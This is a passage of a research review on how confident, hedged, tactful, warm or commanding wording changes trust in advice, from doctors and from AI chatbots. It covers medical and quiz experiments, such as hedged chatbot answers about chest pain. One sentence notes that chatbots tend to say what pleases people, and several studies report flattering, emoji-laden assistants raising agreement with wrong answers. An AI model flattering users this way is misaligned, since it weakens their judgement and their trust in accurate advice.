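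### Confident advisers and uncertain advice

Experiments on advice do give people decisions, although the stakes are usually small. When Sah and colleagues tested the confidence heuristic against the calibration hypothesis, participants guessed strangers' weights from photographs, heard an adviser's estimate and could then revise their own. The researchers measured influence as the share of the distance to the adviser's estimate that a participant moved:

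influence = |final guess − first guess| ÷ |adviser's estimate − first guess|

Someone who first guesses 150 pounds, hears 170 and settles on 165 has moved 15 of the 20 pounds, a score of 0.75.

In the second experiment, which had 377 participants, the effect of confidence depended on whether people learned if the adviser had been right. When they never learned this, a confident adviser's influence scored 0.93 and an unconfident one's 0.60. When they saw the true answer each time, the scores were 0.72 and 0.63, and the difference was not significant. A third group could pay for feedback. Confidence raised the adviser's influence from 0.42 to 0.83 among those who never paid, but made no difference among those who did (0.68 and 0.67). Because people chose whether to pay, the contrast between payers and non-payers may reflect the kind of person who checks rather than the effect of checking.

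Advisers in these experiments expressed confidence as a percentage, which in the first experiment averaged about 95 for the confident advisers and 30 for the others. These percentages are stated likelihoods, so anyone who takes them at face value should rely more on the adviser who gives the higher figure. The experiments show how false precision can mislead people when they have no feedback, but they can't show whether a confident tone has any additional effect when the stated likelihood is the same.

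*Do People Inherently Dislike Uncertain Advice?*, by Gaertig and Simmons (2018), separates how sure an adviser sounds from how certain the advice is. In 11 studies, 4,806 participants received advice and then forecast uncertain events. Most of the studies concerned that day's basketball or baseball games, and participants earned more for correct predictions. The advice was always good, because the researchers took it from betting markets. Advisers differed in whether they opened with "I am not sure but" and in whether they said a team would win or gave its chance of winning.

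*Decision-makers don't dislike uncertain advice* (2022), a blog post that quotes experimental results, reports that participants thought less of advisers who opened with "I am not sure but". However, they thought more of advice such as "There is a 57% chance that the Chicago Cubs will win" than of a flat prediction, and they were no less likely to follow uncertain advice. When they had to choose between an adviser who gave an approximate chance and one who gave a certainty, more than four in five picked the first.

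The word "probably" was an exception. Participants rated "will probably win" below a flat prediction, even though it better reflects the uncertainty of a ball game. A number may suggest that the adviser has done some work, while "probably" could mean anything from slightly better than even to nearly sure.

The blogger, who makes population projections for local councils, wonders why anyone would prefer a 95 per cent chance to a certainty, and suggests that claims of certainty may lack credibility. That seems right for sport, where everyone knows upsets happen. People who ask about chest pain may have less idea how uncertain a diagnosis is, and might believe an answer given with certainty more readily than a baseball fan would. Palmeira and Heath also found that advisers seem more expert when their confidence varies, so an adviser who answers many questions has a reason not to sound equally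 sure every time.

Two further sets of experiments support expressing uncertainty in numbers. Gaertig and Simmons (2023) found that, in all but one of their studies, people were at least as likely to prefer an adviser's estimate to their own when it came with a confidence interval as when it didn't, and often more likely. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles et al., 2020) reports five experiments with 5,780 people, including one on the BBC News website. Participants read facts on subjects such as migration and global warming, with or without a statement of uncertainty, given either as a numerical range or in words. They noticed the uncertainty, but it only slightly reduced their trust in the number and its source, and mostly when it was expressed in words.

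A range shows how wrong a figure might be, while "there is some uncertainty" does not. Because the two formats differ in content as well as tone, these experiments don't establish that people punish verbal hedges for their tone. Trust is also not the same as perceived danger. Still, the experiments consistently indicate that an adviser can put doubt into the estimate without sounding doubtful about everything, such as by saying "about a one in ten chance" instead of "I'm not sure, but probably not".

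### When "possibly" sounds like tact

Hedging can also make a danger seem more likely, because listeners may suspect the speaker of softening bad news. In *Tactful or Doubtful?*, Bonnefon and Villejoubert (2006) proposed that this is why the same probability word suggests a higher chance when the illness is worse. They asked 810 people in France to imagine their family doctor telling them that they would "possibly" suffer from insomnia soon, and to imagine the same for deafness. The two conditions were about equally common in France. For each, participants rated how well every figure from 10 to 100 per cent matched the probability the doctor had in mind. They then said whether the doctor had used "possibly" because he was unsure or because he wanted to be tactful.

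The table gives the average best-fitting probability, with the number of people who read the word each way.

| How people understood the doctor | Insomnia | Deafness |
|---|---|---|
| Unsure whether it would happen | 57% (669 people) | 55% (324 people) |
| Breaking the news tactfully | 71% (141 people) | 74% (486 people) |
| Everyone | 59% | 67% |

Among people who thought the doctor was unsure, deafness sounded no more likely than insomnia. Those who heard tact put the probability much higher for both. What changed with severity was the number who heard tact, from 17 per cent for insomnia to 60 per cent for deafness. That shift is enough to produce the overall difference:

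insomnia: 0.83 × 57 + 0.17 × 71 ≈ 59

deafness: 0.40 × 55 + 0.60 × 74 ≈ 66

The doctor used the same word throughout, so the content was matched as closely as possible. The evidence for causation is weaker, because the researchers did not assign participants to interpret the word as tactful, and participants explained the doctor's motive only after judging the probability. Someone who already thought deafness likely might have decided afterwards that the doctor was being kind. Bonnefon and Villejoubert also excluded 131 people who considered insomnia the worse news, and they asked participants what the doctor believed, which may differ from what a patient would believe.

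Listeners have some reason to suspect that a tactful speaker is understating a risk. In *A direct and comprehensive test of two postulates of politeness theory*, Sirota and Juanchich (2015) asked 132 Americans to imagine telling a friend about a 50 per cent chance of bad news, and to choose one of seven phrases for it, from "a very small probability" to "quite probable". In one scenario, the friend's newly bought second-hand car might break down. Of the people who said they had tried to be tactful, 51 per cent chose a phrase that understated the risk, compared with 14 per cent of those who had simply tried to convey the probability. When the bad news was about falling shares, the figures were 26 and 6 per cent.

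However, about a third of the speakers who only wanted to convey the probability chose a phrase that overstated it, and a few volunteered that they had exaggerated to be on the safe side. The speakers in this study also reported their motives only after choosing their words. Juanchich and Sirota had dealt with that problem earlier, in *Do people really say it is "likely" when they believe it is only "possible"?* (2013), by telling speakers whether to be informative, tactful or cautious. In three experiments, speakers told to be tactful conveyed a different size of risk from those told to be informative, and Sirota and Juanchich describe the difference as a lower stated probability.

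A gentle hedge may not reassure a patient. Someone who hears "it could possibly be your heart" may think the risk is modest, or may conclude that the doctor has seen something dreadful and is preparing them for the news.

### Frightening and commanding messages

Public officials can reassure people too much, as critics said they did in L'Aquila before the 2009 earthquake, but most experiments on public warnings test messages meant to frighten. In *Appealing to Fear*, Tannenbaum and colleagues (2015) combined 248 samples totalling 27,372 people. Messages that aroused more fear improved attitudes, intentions and behaviour by an average of 0.29 standard deviations over comparison messages. The frightening messages worked better when they described a severe threat to which the audience was susceptible, and when they told people they could do something effective about it. Tannenbaum and colleagues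 found no circumstances in which fear backfired.

That last result is hard to reconcile with the extended parallel process model, which predicts that frightened people who see no way of coping will turn away from a warning. *Threatening communication* (Peters, Ruiter and Kok, 2013) used stricter criteria and included only six experiments, which separately varied threat and people's sense that they could cope, and measured actual behaviour. A stronger threat changed behaviour only when people also had good reason to think they could cope (an effect of 0.31). Six experiments are not many, but behaviour is the outcome that matters most here, and the large analysis combines it with attitudes and intentions. Both analyses at least support including something useful to do in a frightening message.

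Neither is strictly about tone, because a fear appeal usually adds facts, pictures or a graver account of the harm. The figure of 0.29 is more useful as a guide to scale. Whole campaigns built to frighten people change outcomes by about that much, so a greeting or a heart emoji will probably change them less. An experiment needs about 190 people in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting an effect of 0.29, and well over 1,500 in each group for an effect a third as large.

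Studies of controlling language keep content more constant, because they can give the same reasons for doing something and change only how forcefully the message is worded. Dillard and Shen (2005), in *On the Nature of Reactance and Its Role in Persuasive Health Communication*, gave students forceful or milder messages about flossing and drinking. Forceful wording made students feel that the message threatened their freedom. This feeling was associated with anger and hostile thoughts, which were in turn associated with worse attitudes and weaker intentions to comply. Rains (2013), in *The Nature of Psychological Reactance Revisited*, combined 20 studies and likewise found that anger and arguing back act together as a single reaction.

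Conversely, people seem to agree to more requests when the speaker reminds them that they can refuse. Carpenter (2013) found this effect in a meta-analysis of 42 studies of the "but you are free" technique, though it was smaller when people did not have to act at once. That matters for medical advice because a person may agree to see a doctor today but drop the idea a few hours later.

These experiments suggest leaving "you must" out of ordinary health advice, but they don't settle what to do in an emergency. Reading an essay on flossing doesn't frighten students, so the results may not apply to someone with crushing chest pain, who may want an order. None of this work shows that people who resent a command also come to see less danger, though reactance theory allows for this.

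### From a person to a chatbot

The studies of written sentences should carry over best, because a chatbot can write "There is a 57% chance" or "you must" exactly as a person can. The consulting-room studies carry over less well. A text chatbot can introduce itself and use the person's name, as Howe and colleagues' provider did to seem warm, but it can't sit closer, make eye contact or be seen handling equipment. The hopeful doctor in the preterm study also had a facial expression that matched the words, which a text chatbot can't reproduce.

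Thomas selected patients with no abnormal physical signs before telling any of them that they would soon be well. The skin-prick volunteers had a harmless reaction that the researchers had caused. In both cases, the researchers had established that reassurance was safe before giving it. A chatbot responding to "tightness across the chest" has not examined the user, and some of its users will have heart problems. The benefits of a positive manner in these trials therefore don't show that the same manner is safe for people whose illness nobody has assessed.

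The effect of tact is harder to predict. When people think a doctor is sparing their feelings, they take "possibly" to mean a higher probability than they otherwise would. Users who assume that a chatbot doesn't try to be tactful might take the word literally, and so find it less alarming than they would from a doctor. Users who have noticed that chatbots tend to say what pleases people might read a higher probability into it instead. An experiment could settle this by giving two groups the same sentence, attributed to a doctor for one and a chatbot for the other, and asking each how likely the illness was and whether the speaker was being tactful.

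People also use chatbots repeatedly, unlike most of the advisers in these experiments. In Sah and colleagues' studies, regular feedback removed the advantage of sounding sure. A regular chatbot user gets plenty of feedback on recipes and spreadsheet formulas, which either work or don't, but very little on whether a pain needed a doctor. If the trust users develop on easy questions extends to medical ones, long experience could leave them more exposed than newcomers to a confident mistake about a symptom.

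## Experiments that vary how confident an AI sounds

Most experiments on the tone of AI answers have varied how sure the answer sounds, usually by adding a hedge. In an early and influential example, *I'm Not Sure, But…* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024), 404 people answered eight yes-or-no medical questions that most lay people could not answer unaided. Some had no AI, while the others saw real answers from Microsoft's Copilot that the researchers had adapted and attributed to a fictional search engine called "AI System A". Everyone could also search the web.

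One group saw answers that opened with a plain "Yes" or "No". For a second group, half the answers opened with a first-person hedge, such as "I'm not sure, but it seems". For a third, half opened with an impersonal hedge, such as "It's not clear, but it seems like". The rest of each answer stayed the same, but the content didn't match perfectly because replacing "Yes" or "No" with a hedge also made the answer less direct.

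The AI was wrong on four of the eight questions, and the hedges appeared at random, so they did not indicate whether an answer was right.

| | No AI | AI, no hedges | AI, first-person hedges | AI, impersonal hedges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gave the same answer as the AI | 58% | 81% | 75% | 78% |
| Correct overall | 74% | 64% | 73% | 68% |
| Correct when the AI was right | 78% | 89% | 90% | 89% |
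| Correct when the AI was wrong | 65% | 33% | 48% | 40% |

First-person hedges significantly lowered agreement with the AI and raised accuracy. Impersonal hedges moved both figures in the same direction, but not significantly.

The random hedges probably helped because people did better without this AI, so anything that sent them back to their own research was likely to improve their answers. In the first-person group, 34 per cent said they had relied partly on their own web search when the AI hedged, compared with 23 per cent when it did not. This is one of the few results here on protective action, but it is self-reported, and the three groups with AI answers did not differ significantly in how often they clicked the links provided.

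Impersonal hedges had the weaker result, but readers did notice them. In the impersonal group, agreement fell from 85 per cent on unhedged answers to 71 per cent on hedged ones, a larger drop than in the first-person group (80 to 73 per cent, not significant). The two groups differed more in how they treated answers without hedges. When an unhedged answer was wrong, 44 per cent of the first-person group still got the question right, compared with 33 per cent of both the impersonal group and people who never saw a hedge.

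So "I'm not sure" may have made people warier of the whole system, while "It's not clear" made them warier of one answer. Participants' explanations fit this reading. In the first-person group, 21 per cent attributed the AI's doubt to its limitations, compared with 7 per cent in the impersonal group, who more often blamed conflicting sources or a hard question. The first-person group was also less inclined to use the system in future. But Kim and colleagues had not planned to analyse right and wrong answers separately, so that comparison needs a new test.

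### Confidence wording and length

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) measured how likely people thought an AI's answer was to be right. The 301 participants judged answers from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and GPT-4o to exam and trivia questions. Newer models have since surpassed all three. In the main experiment, the answers expressed low, medium or high confidence ("I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure") and came in three lengths.

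Each step up in stated confidence made participants think the answer was more likely to be right, and so did extra length. The median length was 64 to 115 words for the long explanations and 24 to 34 for the short ones, depending on the model. The shortest versions gave only the answer and the statement of confidence.

Longer explanations did not help participants tell right answers from wrong ones. Steyvers and colleagues measured how often a participant gave a randomly chosen right answer a higher probability of being correct than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing would score 50 per cent. Participants scored 54 per cent with long explanations and 57 per cent with none. The models' internal probabilities scored 75 to 78 per cent, so they contained useful information about the models' errors that the ordinary explanations did not include.

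Readers may therefore believe a warmer answer more simply because it is longer.

The effect of the confidence wording is harder to interpret. Participants had to say how likely the answer was to be right, and "I am not sure" is a direct reply to that question. By van Elswyk's reasoning, the hedge was then close to being part of the answer's content rather than its tone. The researchers also told the models to explain why they were unsure, which added new reasons for doubt. In one question, two carts collide and stick together, and the right answer was that they then have the same velocity, but a low-confidence explanation suggested that they might be moving in different directions. Another low-confidence explanation ended by naming a different answer as correct. The shortest versions avoid this problem, but the main comparison averages over all three lengths.

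Steyvers and colleagues then estimated what would happen if the wording matched the model's internal probability. They kept only the judgements where the two already matched, such as when the model gave an answer a low probability and the explanation included "I am not sure". In this subset, participants' scores for telling right answers from wrong ones were between 65 and 69 per cent, up from about 59 or 60 per cent with ordinary explanations. The researchers chose the cut-offs for "low" and "high" using the same data, so the gain might be smaller in a new experiment.

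Even then, participants' own answers to the exam questions did not improve. They chose the AI's answer 82 per cent of the time. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33 per cent of the time, while the AI was right on 39 per cent of those questions. They were better at judging which answers to doubt, but they had no better answers of their own. Kim and colleagues' participants, by contrast, could use the web, and a user with a tight chest can see a doctor if doubt prompts a visit.

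Stated confidence also seems to matter less once people learn whether the answer was right, as Sah and colleagues found with human advisers. *When Should I Trust This?* (2026) reports a test of several ways a chatbot can indicate an answer's reliability, including confidence wording. After participants learned whether an answer was correct, its correctness strongly affected their impression of the chatbot, but the type of indicator made no significant difference.

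### Where the hedges fall

Hedges on right answers have a cost, and Kim and colleagues' figures give an idea of its size. In the impersonal group, a hedge on a wrong answer raised the share of people who got the question right by 15.2 percentage points. A hedge on a right answer lowered it by 11.7 points. If those effects held for other systems, random hedging would make users more accurate only when

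15.2 × (1 − *a*) > 11.7 × *a*

where *a* is the share of questions the AI gets right. That works out at *a* below about 0.57. The same sum for first-person hedges gives roughly 0.7. These are rough figures, and they count rejecting a right answer as no worse than accepting a wrong one. Still, they show that random hedges helped partly because the AI was wrong half the time. A system that is right nine times in ten needs to put its hedges mostly on its mistakes.

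Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley (2026), in *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration*, tested the placement of hedges directly. In their puzzle task, a person sees a target pattern and an AI sees 24 similar-looking pieces. The person describes a piece, such as "the pink spiral piece", and the AI picks one. "Referential uncertainty" is doubt about which piece the description refers to.

In one experiment, 210 participants viewed recorded exchanges between a person and an AI from the person's side and said whether they would accept each move. The AI had picked the right piece 36 per cent of the time. Participants who saw its original messages accepted 79 per cent of the right moves and 78 per cent of the wrong ones, so they could not tell right moves from wrong ones.

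Another group saw messages that also described the chosen piece precisely. Two more groups saw these descriptions with the same kind of hedge added to some. For one group, the researchers, who knew the correct piece, added hedges only to wrong moves. For the other, they used the model's probabilities for which piece was intended, and added a hedge when these were spread widely across the pieces. The table shows how often participants accepted the moves that received a hedge.

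| Move and source of the hedge | Accepted with description only | Accepted with description and hedge |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong, researchers' knowledge | 59% | 34% |
| Wrong, model's uncertainty | 57% | 41% |
| Right, model's uncertainty | 87% | 49% |

The first drop is statistically significant. The second is not, though with about 42 people in each group the experiment could easily have missed a real effect of that size. Poelitz and colleagues report the third only as a description of their data. All three changes are in the same direction, and the AI sounded about equally unsure to both groups overall. The simplest explanation is that hedging makes people less likely to accept a move, whether the move is good or bad.

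The model's uncertainty was a poor guide to where hedges should go. It placed 29 on wrong moves and 13 on right ones, a hit rate of 69 per cent. Since 64 per cent of all moves were wrong, random placement would have done almost as well. The table gives a rough idea of the result if one person judged each of the 42 hedged moves:

wrong moves no longer accepted: 29 × 0.16 ≈ 4.6

right moves no longer accepted: 13 × 0.38 ≈ 4.9

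The hedges would have deterred participants from about as many good moves as bad ones. So whether a model hedges mainly when it is wrong matters at least as much as how often it hedges.

Showing uncertainty can also discourage people from checking an AI's answer. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) compared ways of marking doubt at different levels of detail, from individual words or parts of words to the whole answer. Participants who saw doubt marked on the relations within an answer clicked fewer links and ran fewer web searches, though they agreed with the AI no more often. The paper suggests that people may treat the AI's marks of uncertainty as a substitute for checking. Kim and colleagues' first-person group reported the opposite. The format may explain the difference, since "I'm not sure" gives readers a reason to look elsewhere, while detailed marks may make it look as if someone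 has already checked the answer.

### Explanations, questions and deliberate nonsense

An answer can avoid sounding final without using a hedge. Sabouri, Saghi and colleagues (2026) tested eight "rhetorical patterns" in *It Matters How You Say It*, with 98 people who judged whether 40 claims were true. Participants made a first guess, then could ask for advice and change their minds.

The baseline pattern, "oracle", stated the key evidence plainly. "Scaffold explanation" laid out the reasoning from the evidence one step at a time. "Socratic questioning" replied with a question. For example, someone judging whether Phil Knight created the company ASICS read "How are Nike and ASICS connected?" Other patterns were designed to mislead people or left out the crucial fact. "Triggering distrust" included absurdities, such as noble gases "maintaining high-class stature".

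Participants' average accuracy rose from 56 per cent before the AI's advice to 72 per cent after it. The scaffold explanation and oracle patterns were among the most helpful, and scaffold explanation raised accuracy by about 22 percentage points. Socratic questioning produced no significant gain in accuracy, although participants spent 18 seconds longer per claim with it than with oracle. They still became more confident in their answers under every pattern, including Socratic questioning.

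People also did not prefer the patterns that helped them most. Their clear favourite was "alternative framing", which surrounded the evidence with loosely related context, but its gain of about 10 points was not significant. Oracle and scaffold explanation ranked in the middle. One participant disliked the confusing questions in another pattern but added that "it seems I got more statements correct with this pattern". Participants generally wanted short advice that let them finish quickly. A developer who chose the style users liked best could therefore pick one that improved their judgement less.

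It is less clear that style caused the differences in accuracy. Several patterns changed or withheld facts. Each pattern also had its own five claims, the same for every participant, so some patterns may have had easier claims. Because 65 per cent of all the claims were false, someone who grew suspicious and answered "false" more often would have scored better without getting better at spotting falsehoods. This may be why the absurd advice raised accuracy by 18 points. Sabouri and colleagues describe the study as exploratory.

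The effect of tone may also depend on the task and the user. *Do Expressions Change Decisions?* (Okoso, Yang and Baba, 2025) varied the tone of AI explanations in three settings: recommending films, helping people form an opinion and predicting whether an offender would reoffend. Tone's influence on decisions differed between the settings and was stronger for older users. Results from trivia questions may therefore not apply to older people asking about symptoms such as chest pain.

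### Confident and tentative medical advice

*But it sounded confident* (Denecke and Gabarron, 2026) came closer to that situation. Its 115 participants, most of them in Germany, the United Kingdom and Switzerland, read 15 short exchanges between a user and a medical chatbot, three on each of five problems: chest pain, a rash, a headache with disturbed vision, heartburn and a child with a high fever. They rated whether the advice was accurate, whether the chatbot sounded confident, whether they would follow the advice and whether they would seek a second opinion.

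Denecke and Gabarron concluded that tone had little influence, but their design cannot show whether this is true. An AI tool wrote the exchanges, and the researchers did not test every combination of accuracy, tone and the presence of a disclaimer. No two exchanges had matching content, so comparing the two tones also means comparing different symptoms and advice. Everyone read the exchanges in the same order, so practice or tiredness could have affected the later ratings. No clinician checked which advice was accurate.

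The researchers also did not check the wording of the two tones. One answer meant to sound tentative, about the headache with disturbed vision, began "It's probably just eye strain or dehydration." "Probably" is a hedge, but "just" makes the problem sound minor, so most readers would take the sentence as reassurance.

The statistical tests don't compare the tones either. For each exchange, they compare how confident the chatbot sounded with how willing participants were to follow it. The main model of trust includes the accuracy of the advice but leaves out its tone. The published averages for each exchange do allow a rough comparison, with ratings out of 7:

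| Advice | Intended tone | Exchanges | "Sounds confident" | "I would follow the advice" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | Confident | 5 | 5.4 | 5.1 |
| Accurate | Tentative | 5 | 5.3 | 5.2 |
| Inaccurate | Confident | 3 | 4.0 | 2.6 |
| Inaccurate | Tentative | 2 | 4.1 | 3.7 |

Participants' ratings of how confident the advice sounded differed by more than a point between accurate and inaccurate advice, but by only about 0.1 between the two intended tones. Participants may have given lower ratings on every measure to advice they thought was wrong, much as patients in Tanco and colleagues' study found a doctor more compassionate when the news was better. Or the tentative answers may not have sounded tentative. Either way, the ratings are weak evidence of what a real difference in confidence would do.

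The last column suggests a more worrying pattern. Participants were about a point more willing to follow inaccurate advice when its intended tone was tentative. They were also more likely to believe it. The two tentative answers convinced 27 and 36 per cent of participants that they were accurate, compared with 11 to 22 per cent for the three confident ones.

Five exchanges can't show that tone was the cause. One of the confident answers told the user to ignore heartburn because it "is never dangerous", a claim that is easy to doubt in any tone. But a mild "it's probably just" could plausibly make false reassurance harder to spot than a flat dismissal does. If so, hedging could make some bad advice more persuasive. An experiment that varies the tone of answers while keeping their content the same could test this.

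The results on disclaimers are just as hard to interpret. Among the exchanges with a disclaimer, the share of participants who would seek a second opinion ranged from 50 per cent, for accurate advice about a rash, to 89 per cent, for the bad heartburn advice. In some exchanges without a disclaimer, the share was also close to 90 per cent. The symptom and the quality of the advice probably account for much of this variation. The disclaimers also varied, from "I am an AI and cannot diagnose" to a request to consult a healthcare provider, and the one in the heartburn exchange came straight after the instruction to ignore the problem. Denecke and Gabarron recommend explicit statements of risk over reliance on tone or generic disclaimers, but they did not test this recommendation.

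### Agreement, trust and danger

Automation researchers distinguish trust, an attitude, from reliance, a behaviour, as *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) points out. Most of these experiments measured trust, reliance, or participants' judgement of whether the AI was right. None of the five described at length above measured perceived hazard as a main outcome. Kim and colleagues' participants answered general medical questions and had no symptom of their own to worry about, and a wrong move in Poelitz and colleagues' puzzle had no consequences.

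There is almost as little evidence on protective action. Most of it comes from two experiments that recorded web searches and link clicks, and from Denecke and Gabarron, who asked people whether they would seek a second opinion about an imaginary illness.

Users who agree less with an AI's answer may see more danger or less, depending on what the answer said. A hedge that makes them doubt "it seems like a strained muscle" may send them to a doctor, while a hedge that makes them doubt "see a doctor today" may keep them at home. Kim and colleagues' measure would show lower agreement in both cases. To distinguish the two, researchers would have to hedge both kinds of advice and record what users did about the symptom.

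## Experiments that vary the warmth of an AI adviser

An answer can be warm in many ways, so researchers have tested praise, emoji, sympathy, informality and politeness, which makes their results hard to compare. The advice also differed, with some chatbots urging people to protect themselves and others playing down a danger or answering quiz questions.

### The flood budget

The most tightly controlled test is Yazan and colleagues' flood-barrier experiment, set in the fictional city of Harborview. Experts had recommended a budget to cover the project's risks, but it would leave less money for other public services. The 407 participants, all in the United Kingdom, said whether they would approve the budget and rated their confidence in the experts' evaluation from 0 to 100. They then questioned an assistant built on OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and answered both questions again.

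The assistant gave everyone the same arguments against the experts, but did not openly disagree with them or recommend a decision. Half the participants got the warm version, which used praise and emoji. Separately, half got explanations that referred to their job, studies or hobbies, so a nurse might get an analogy from hospital work.

| Assistant | Average fall in confidence in the experts | Initial approvers who then rejected the budget |
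|---|---|---|
| Neutral, no personal references | 11.5 points | 60% (41 of 68) |
| Neutral, personal references | 4.4 points | 54% (39 of 72) |
| Warm, no personal references | 4.0 points | 58% (42 of 73) |
| Warm, personal references | 8.2 points | 56% (44 of 78) |

The plain assistant, which used neither warmth nor personal references, lowered confidence in the experts most. Adding only warmth reduced this effect by 7 to 8 points, depending on the statistical model, and adding only personal references reduced it by about as much. The assistant with both was nearly as persuasive as the plain one, and the 3.6-point difference between them was not statistically significant.

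Warmth reduced persuasion in only one half of the experiment. In the other half, where people received personal references, the warm assistant was 4 points more persuasive than the neutral one, although the 95 per cent confidence interval ran from 2.6 points less to 10.6 more. Averaged over everyone, warmth reduced persuasion by 1.9 points, which was not significant. The effect of warmth differed significantly between the two halves, but this result comes from one experiment and needs repeating.

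Yazan and colleagues suggest that personal references suit a friendly assistant but seem out of place from a neutral one. They also suggest that praise may have looked like a sales technique, or that emoji made the assistant seem less competent. The emoji explanation resembles the compensation effect, in which extra warmth makes a speaker seem less able. The experiment can't test this explanation properly because its scale for "competent trust" covered the assistant's impartiality, honesty and integrity, but not its knowledge of flood barriers.

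The emoji are a reason for caution. The warm version scored 5.4 out of 7 for warmth, compared with 4.2 for the plainest one. But a smiling face is an odd way to show warmth in a discussion of public spending, and nobody in the scenario was upset or needed sympathy. A chatbot that replied "That sounds frightening" to someone with a tight chest might have quite a different effect.

Length doesn't explain the result, since neutral answers and warm answers without personal references both averaged about 98 words. Readability is a possible but doubtful explanation. The researchers couldn't separate it from warmth, because the warm answers scored 34 on the Flesch reading-ease scale, where higher numbers mean easier text, and the neutral ones scored 26. Adjusting for readability shrank the estimated effect of warmth alone by about a third, but readability did not itself predict how far confidence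 fell.

Statistical power is a bigger problem. The researchers calculated the smallest effect that their experiment had an 80 per cent chance of detecting. For warmth alone, it is roughly 9.5 points of confidence, more than the effect they found. When an experiment is too small to detect an effect reliably, the estimates that reach significance tend to be exaggerated, so the true figure may well be below 7 points.

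The decisions are even weaker evidence about small effects. Across the combined groups, 80 of the 140 initial approvers who used a neutral assistant later rejected the budget, as did 86 of the 151 who used a warm one, or 57 per cent in each case. But a rough 95 per cent confidence interval for the difference runs from 12 percentage points fewer rejections with warmth to 11 points more. The experiment could therefore have missed a 10-point change in the share of people who keep a safeguard, which would matter a good deal.

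The overall shift towards rejection is much clearer than any effect of tone. Only 11 of the 116 people who had first rejected the budget switched to approving it. No group reconsidered without an assistant, so some people might have switched anyway, but the imbalance suggests that the arguments were persuasive in any tone. The question also asked about approving the budget "as is", so someone who wanted only a small cut could have answered "no".

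The participants also had nothing to lose, because those who rejected the budget would never see Harborview flood. People with homes on a real flood plain might examine the arguments more carefully, or they might be more eager to hear that the experts had exaggerated.

### A friendly helper in a quiz

The same researchers found nearly the opposite in another experiment, reported in *The Decision to Verify* (Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne, 2026). They gave 199 people six difficult multiple-choice questions, such as which South American country has the most plant biodiversity after Brazil. A chatbot suggested an answer to each, and three were wrong. For the warm version, a model rewrote the neutral answers, adding "Amazing question!" at the start, emotional words and emoji in the middle, and a friendly offer of more help at the end.

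When the chatbot was wrong, the odds that participants chose its answer were about twice as high with the warm version (*p* = 0.030). The odds were also nearly twice as high when it was right (*p* = 0.057). The researchers present the first result as evidence that warmth increases overreliance, but the two estimates are so close that warmth probably increased agreement in general. There is little reason to think it had a larger effect when the chatbot was wrong.

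Warmth also did not detectably reduce accuracy on the questions that the chatbot got wrong. But each question had four options, so people who rejected the chatbot's wrong answer could still pick another wrong one. The statistical models also adjusted for trust in chatbots and for how hard participants thought each question was for the chatbot. Participants rated both after seeing the answers, so warmth could have affected the ratings, and adjusting for them could then distort the estimated effect of warmth.

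This experiment has better evidence on checking than most because a browser extension recorded which pages participants visited. Checking seemed to be a habit, since 82 people consulted ordinary websites on all six questions and 63 on none. Those who trusted chatbots more checked less. Warmth had no detectable effect on whether people checked these sites, but the estimate was extremely imprecise, compatible with anything from a tenth to three times the odds of checking.

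Warmth increased agreement in the quiz but not in the flood experiment. The flood participants had already heard from experts, so a flattering assistant that undermined the experts may have looked suspicious, whereas nobody had contradicted the chatbot in the quiz. Yazan and colleagues suggest that warmth matters most when people feel unsure, and that a made-up budget gave participants little reason to care whether they were wrong. These explanations came after the results, so they still need to be tested.

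### Which risk did shoppers see?

*Rethinking conversation styles of chatbots from the customer perspective* (Xiao, Yazan and Situmeang, 2025) describes an online-shopping experiment that assigned 320 people to a chatbot that was warm or cold and competent or incompetent. Customers perceived less risk with the warm chatbot, but warmth did not make them more willing to accept it. Competence increased acceptance without reducing perceived risk.

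The risk that worries a shopper is usually that the purchase will go wrong, for instance because the product disappoints or the seller misuses their card details. That risk arises only if they buy, so it is much closer to advice risk than to hazard risk, and the finding is not proof that a friendly chatbot makes danger look smaller. The equivalent for the user with the tight chest would be feeling more comfortable about seeing a doctor, which they could do without thinking their heart is less likely to be the cause.

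The finding is also hard to reconcile with Reani and colleagues' investment study, in which people who trusted the adviser's competence more saw less risk in its advice. Perhaps shoppers mainly fear being cheated, so signs of good intentions reassure them, while investors mainly fear bad judgement. The result is even harder to apply because the study compared a warm chatbot with a cold one. Coldness may have alarmed customers more than warmth reassured them, and few developers are choosing between the two.

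### Advice to take precautions

The flood assistant advised against a safeguard, but in Su's 2026 University of Washington thesis, *How Supportive and Precise AI Communication Styles Influence Adherence to AI Advice*, following the chatbot meant taking precautions. The 227 participants read about a woman called Anna, who had either received a security alert about her Google account or noticed changes in how many bus passengers wore masks after an outbreak of respiratory disease. Anna asked a chatbot what to do, and participants said how likely they would be to follow its advice in her place.

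The precise chatbot told Anna to "take the following steps" and listed them. The supportive one first said that it understood how she might feel and asked what worried her most. It then listed much the same steps as things people in her situation "can do", and invited her to say more. Its answers were much longer and its recommendations sounded more optional, so the two styles differed in more than warmth. Participants rated the supportive chatbot only slightly more supportive than the precise one (5.69 versus 5.36 out of 7).

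Su used questions based on McAllister's to measure trust in the chatbot's competence and trust in its care. Supportive wording raised trust in its care by 0.36 points on a seven-point scale. It also seemed to lower trust in its competence by 0.26 points, though this was not quite significant. The two kinds of trust had very different links with people's intentions. Each extra point of trust in competence went with 0.63 points more willingness to follow the advice, while each point of trust in care went with only 0.08 points more, which was not significant. Multiplying the figures gives a rough idea of what supportive wording would do through each:

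through trust in competence: −0.256 × 0.628 ≈ −0.16

through trust in care: 0.356 × 0.080 ≈ +0.03

By this calculation, the supportive chatbot would make people less inclined to protect themselves, by about 0.13 points out of 7. That effect is too small and uncertain to count as a finding, but it shows how users could like a chatbot more without more of them changing their passwords.

Trust in the chatbot's competence was associated with following its advice in both the high-risk and low-risk stories, but trust in its care was associated with following it only in the low-risk ones. In the high-risk stories Anna was in her sixties or seventies and the threat was close, while in the low-risk ones she was a college student. People who feel threatened may want an adviser who knows what to do more than one who sympathises, but Su did not randomly assign trust, so the results don't show that either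 kind of trust led people to follow the advice.

Su also collected data that could show whether tone affects perceived hazard risk. After reading the conversation, participants rated how risky Anna's situation felt and how likely something bad was to happen. Su used these ratings to confirm that the high-risk stories seemed more dangerous, but did not compare the ratings between the supportive and precise styles. That comparison would need no new participants and would address this report's main question more directly than anything in the flood or shopping experiments.

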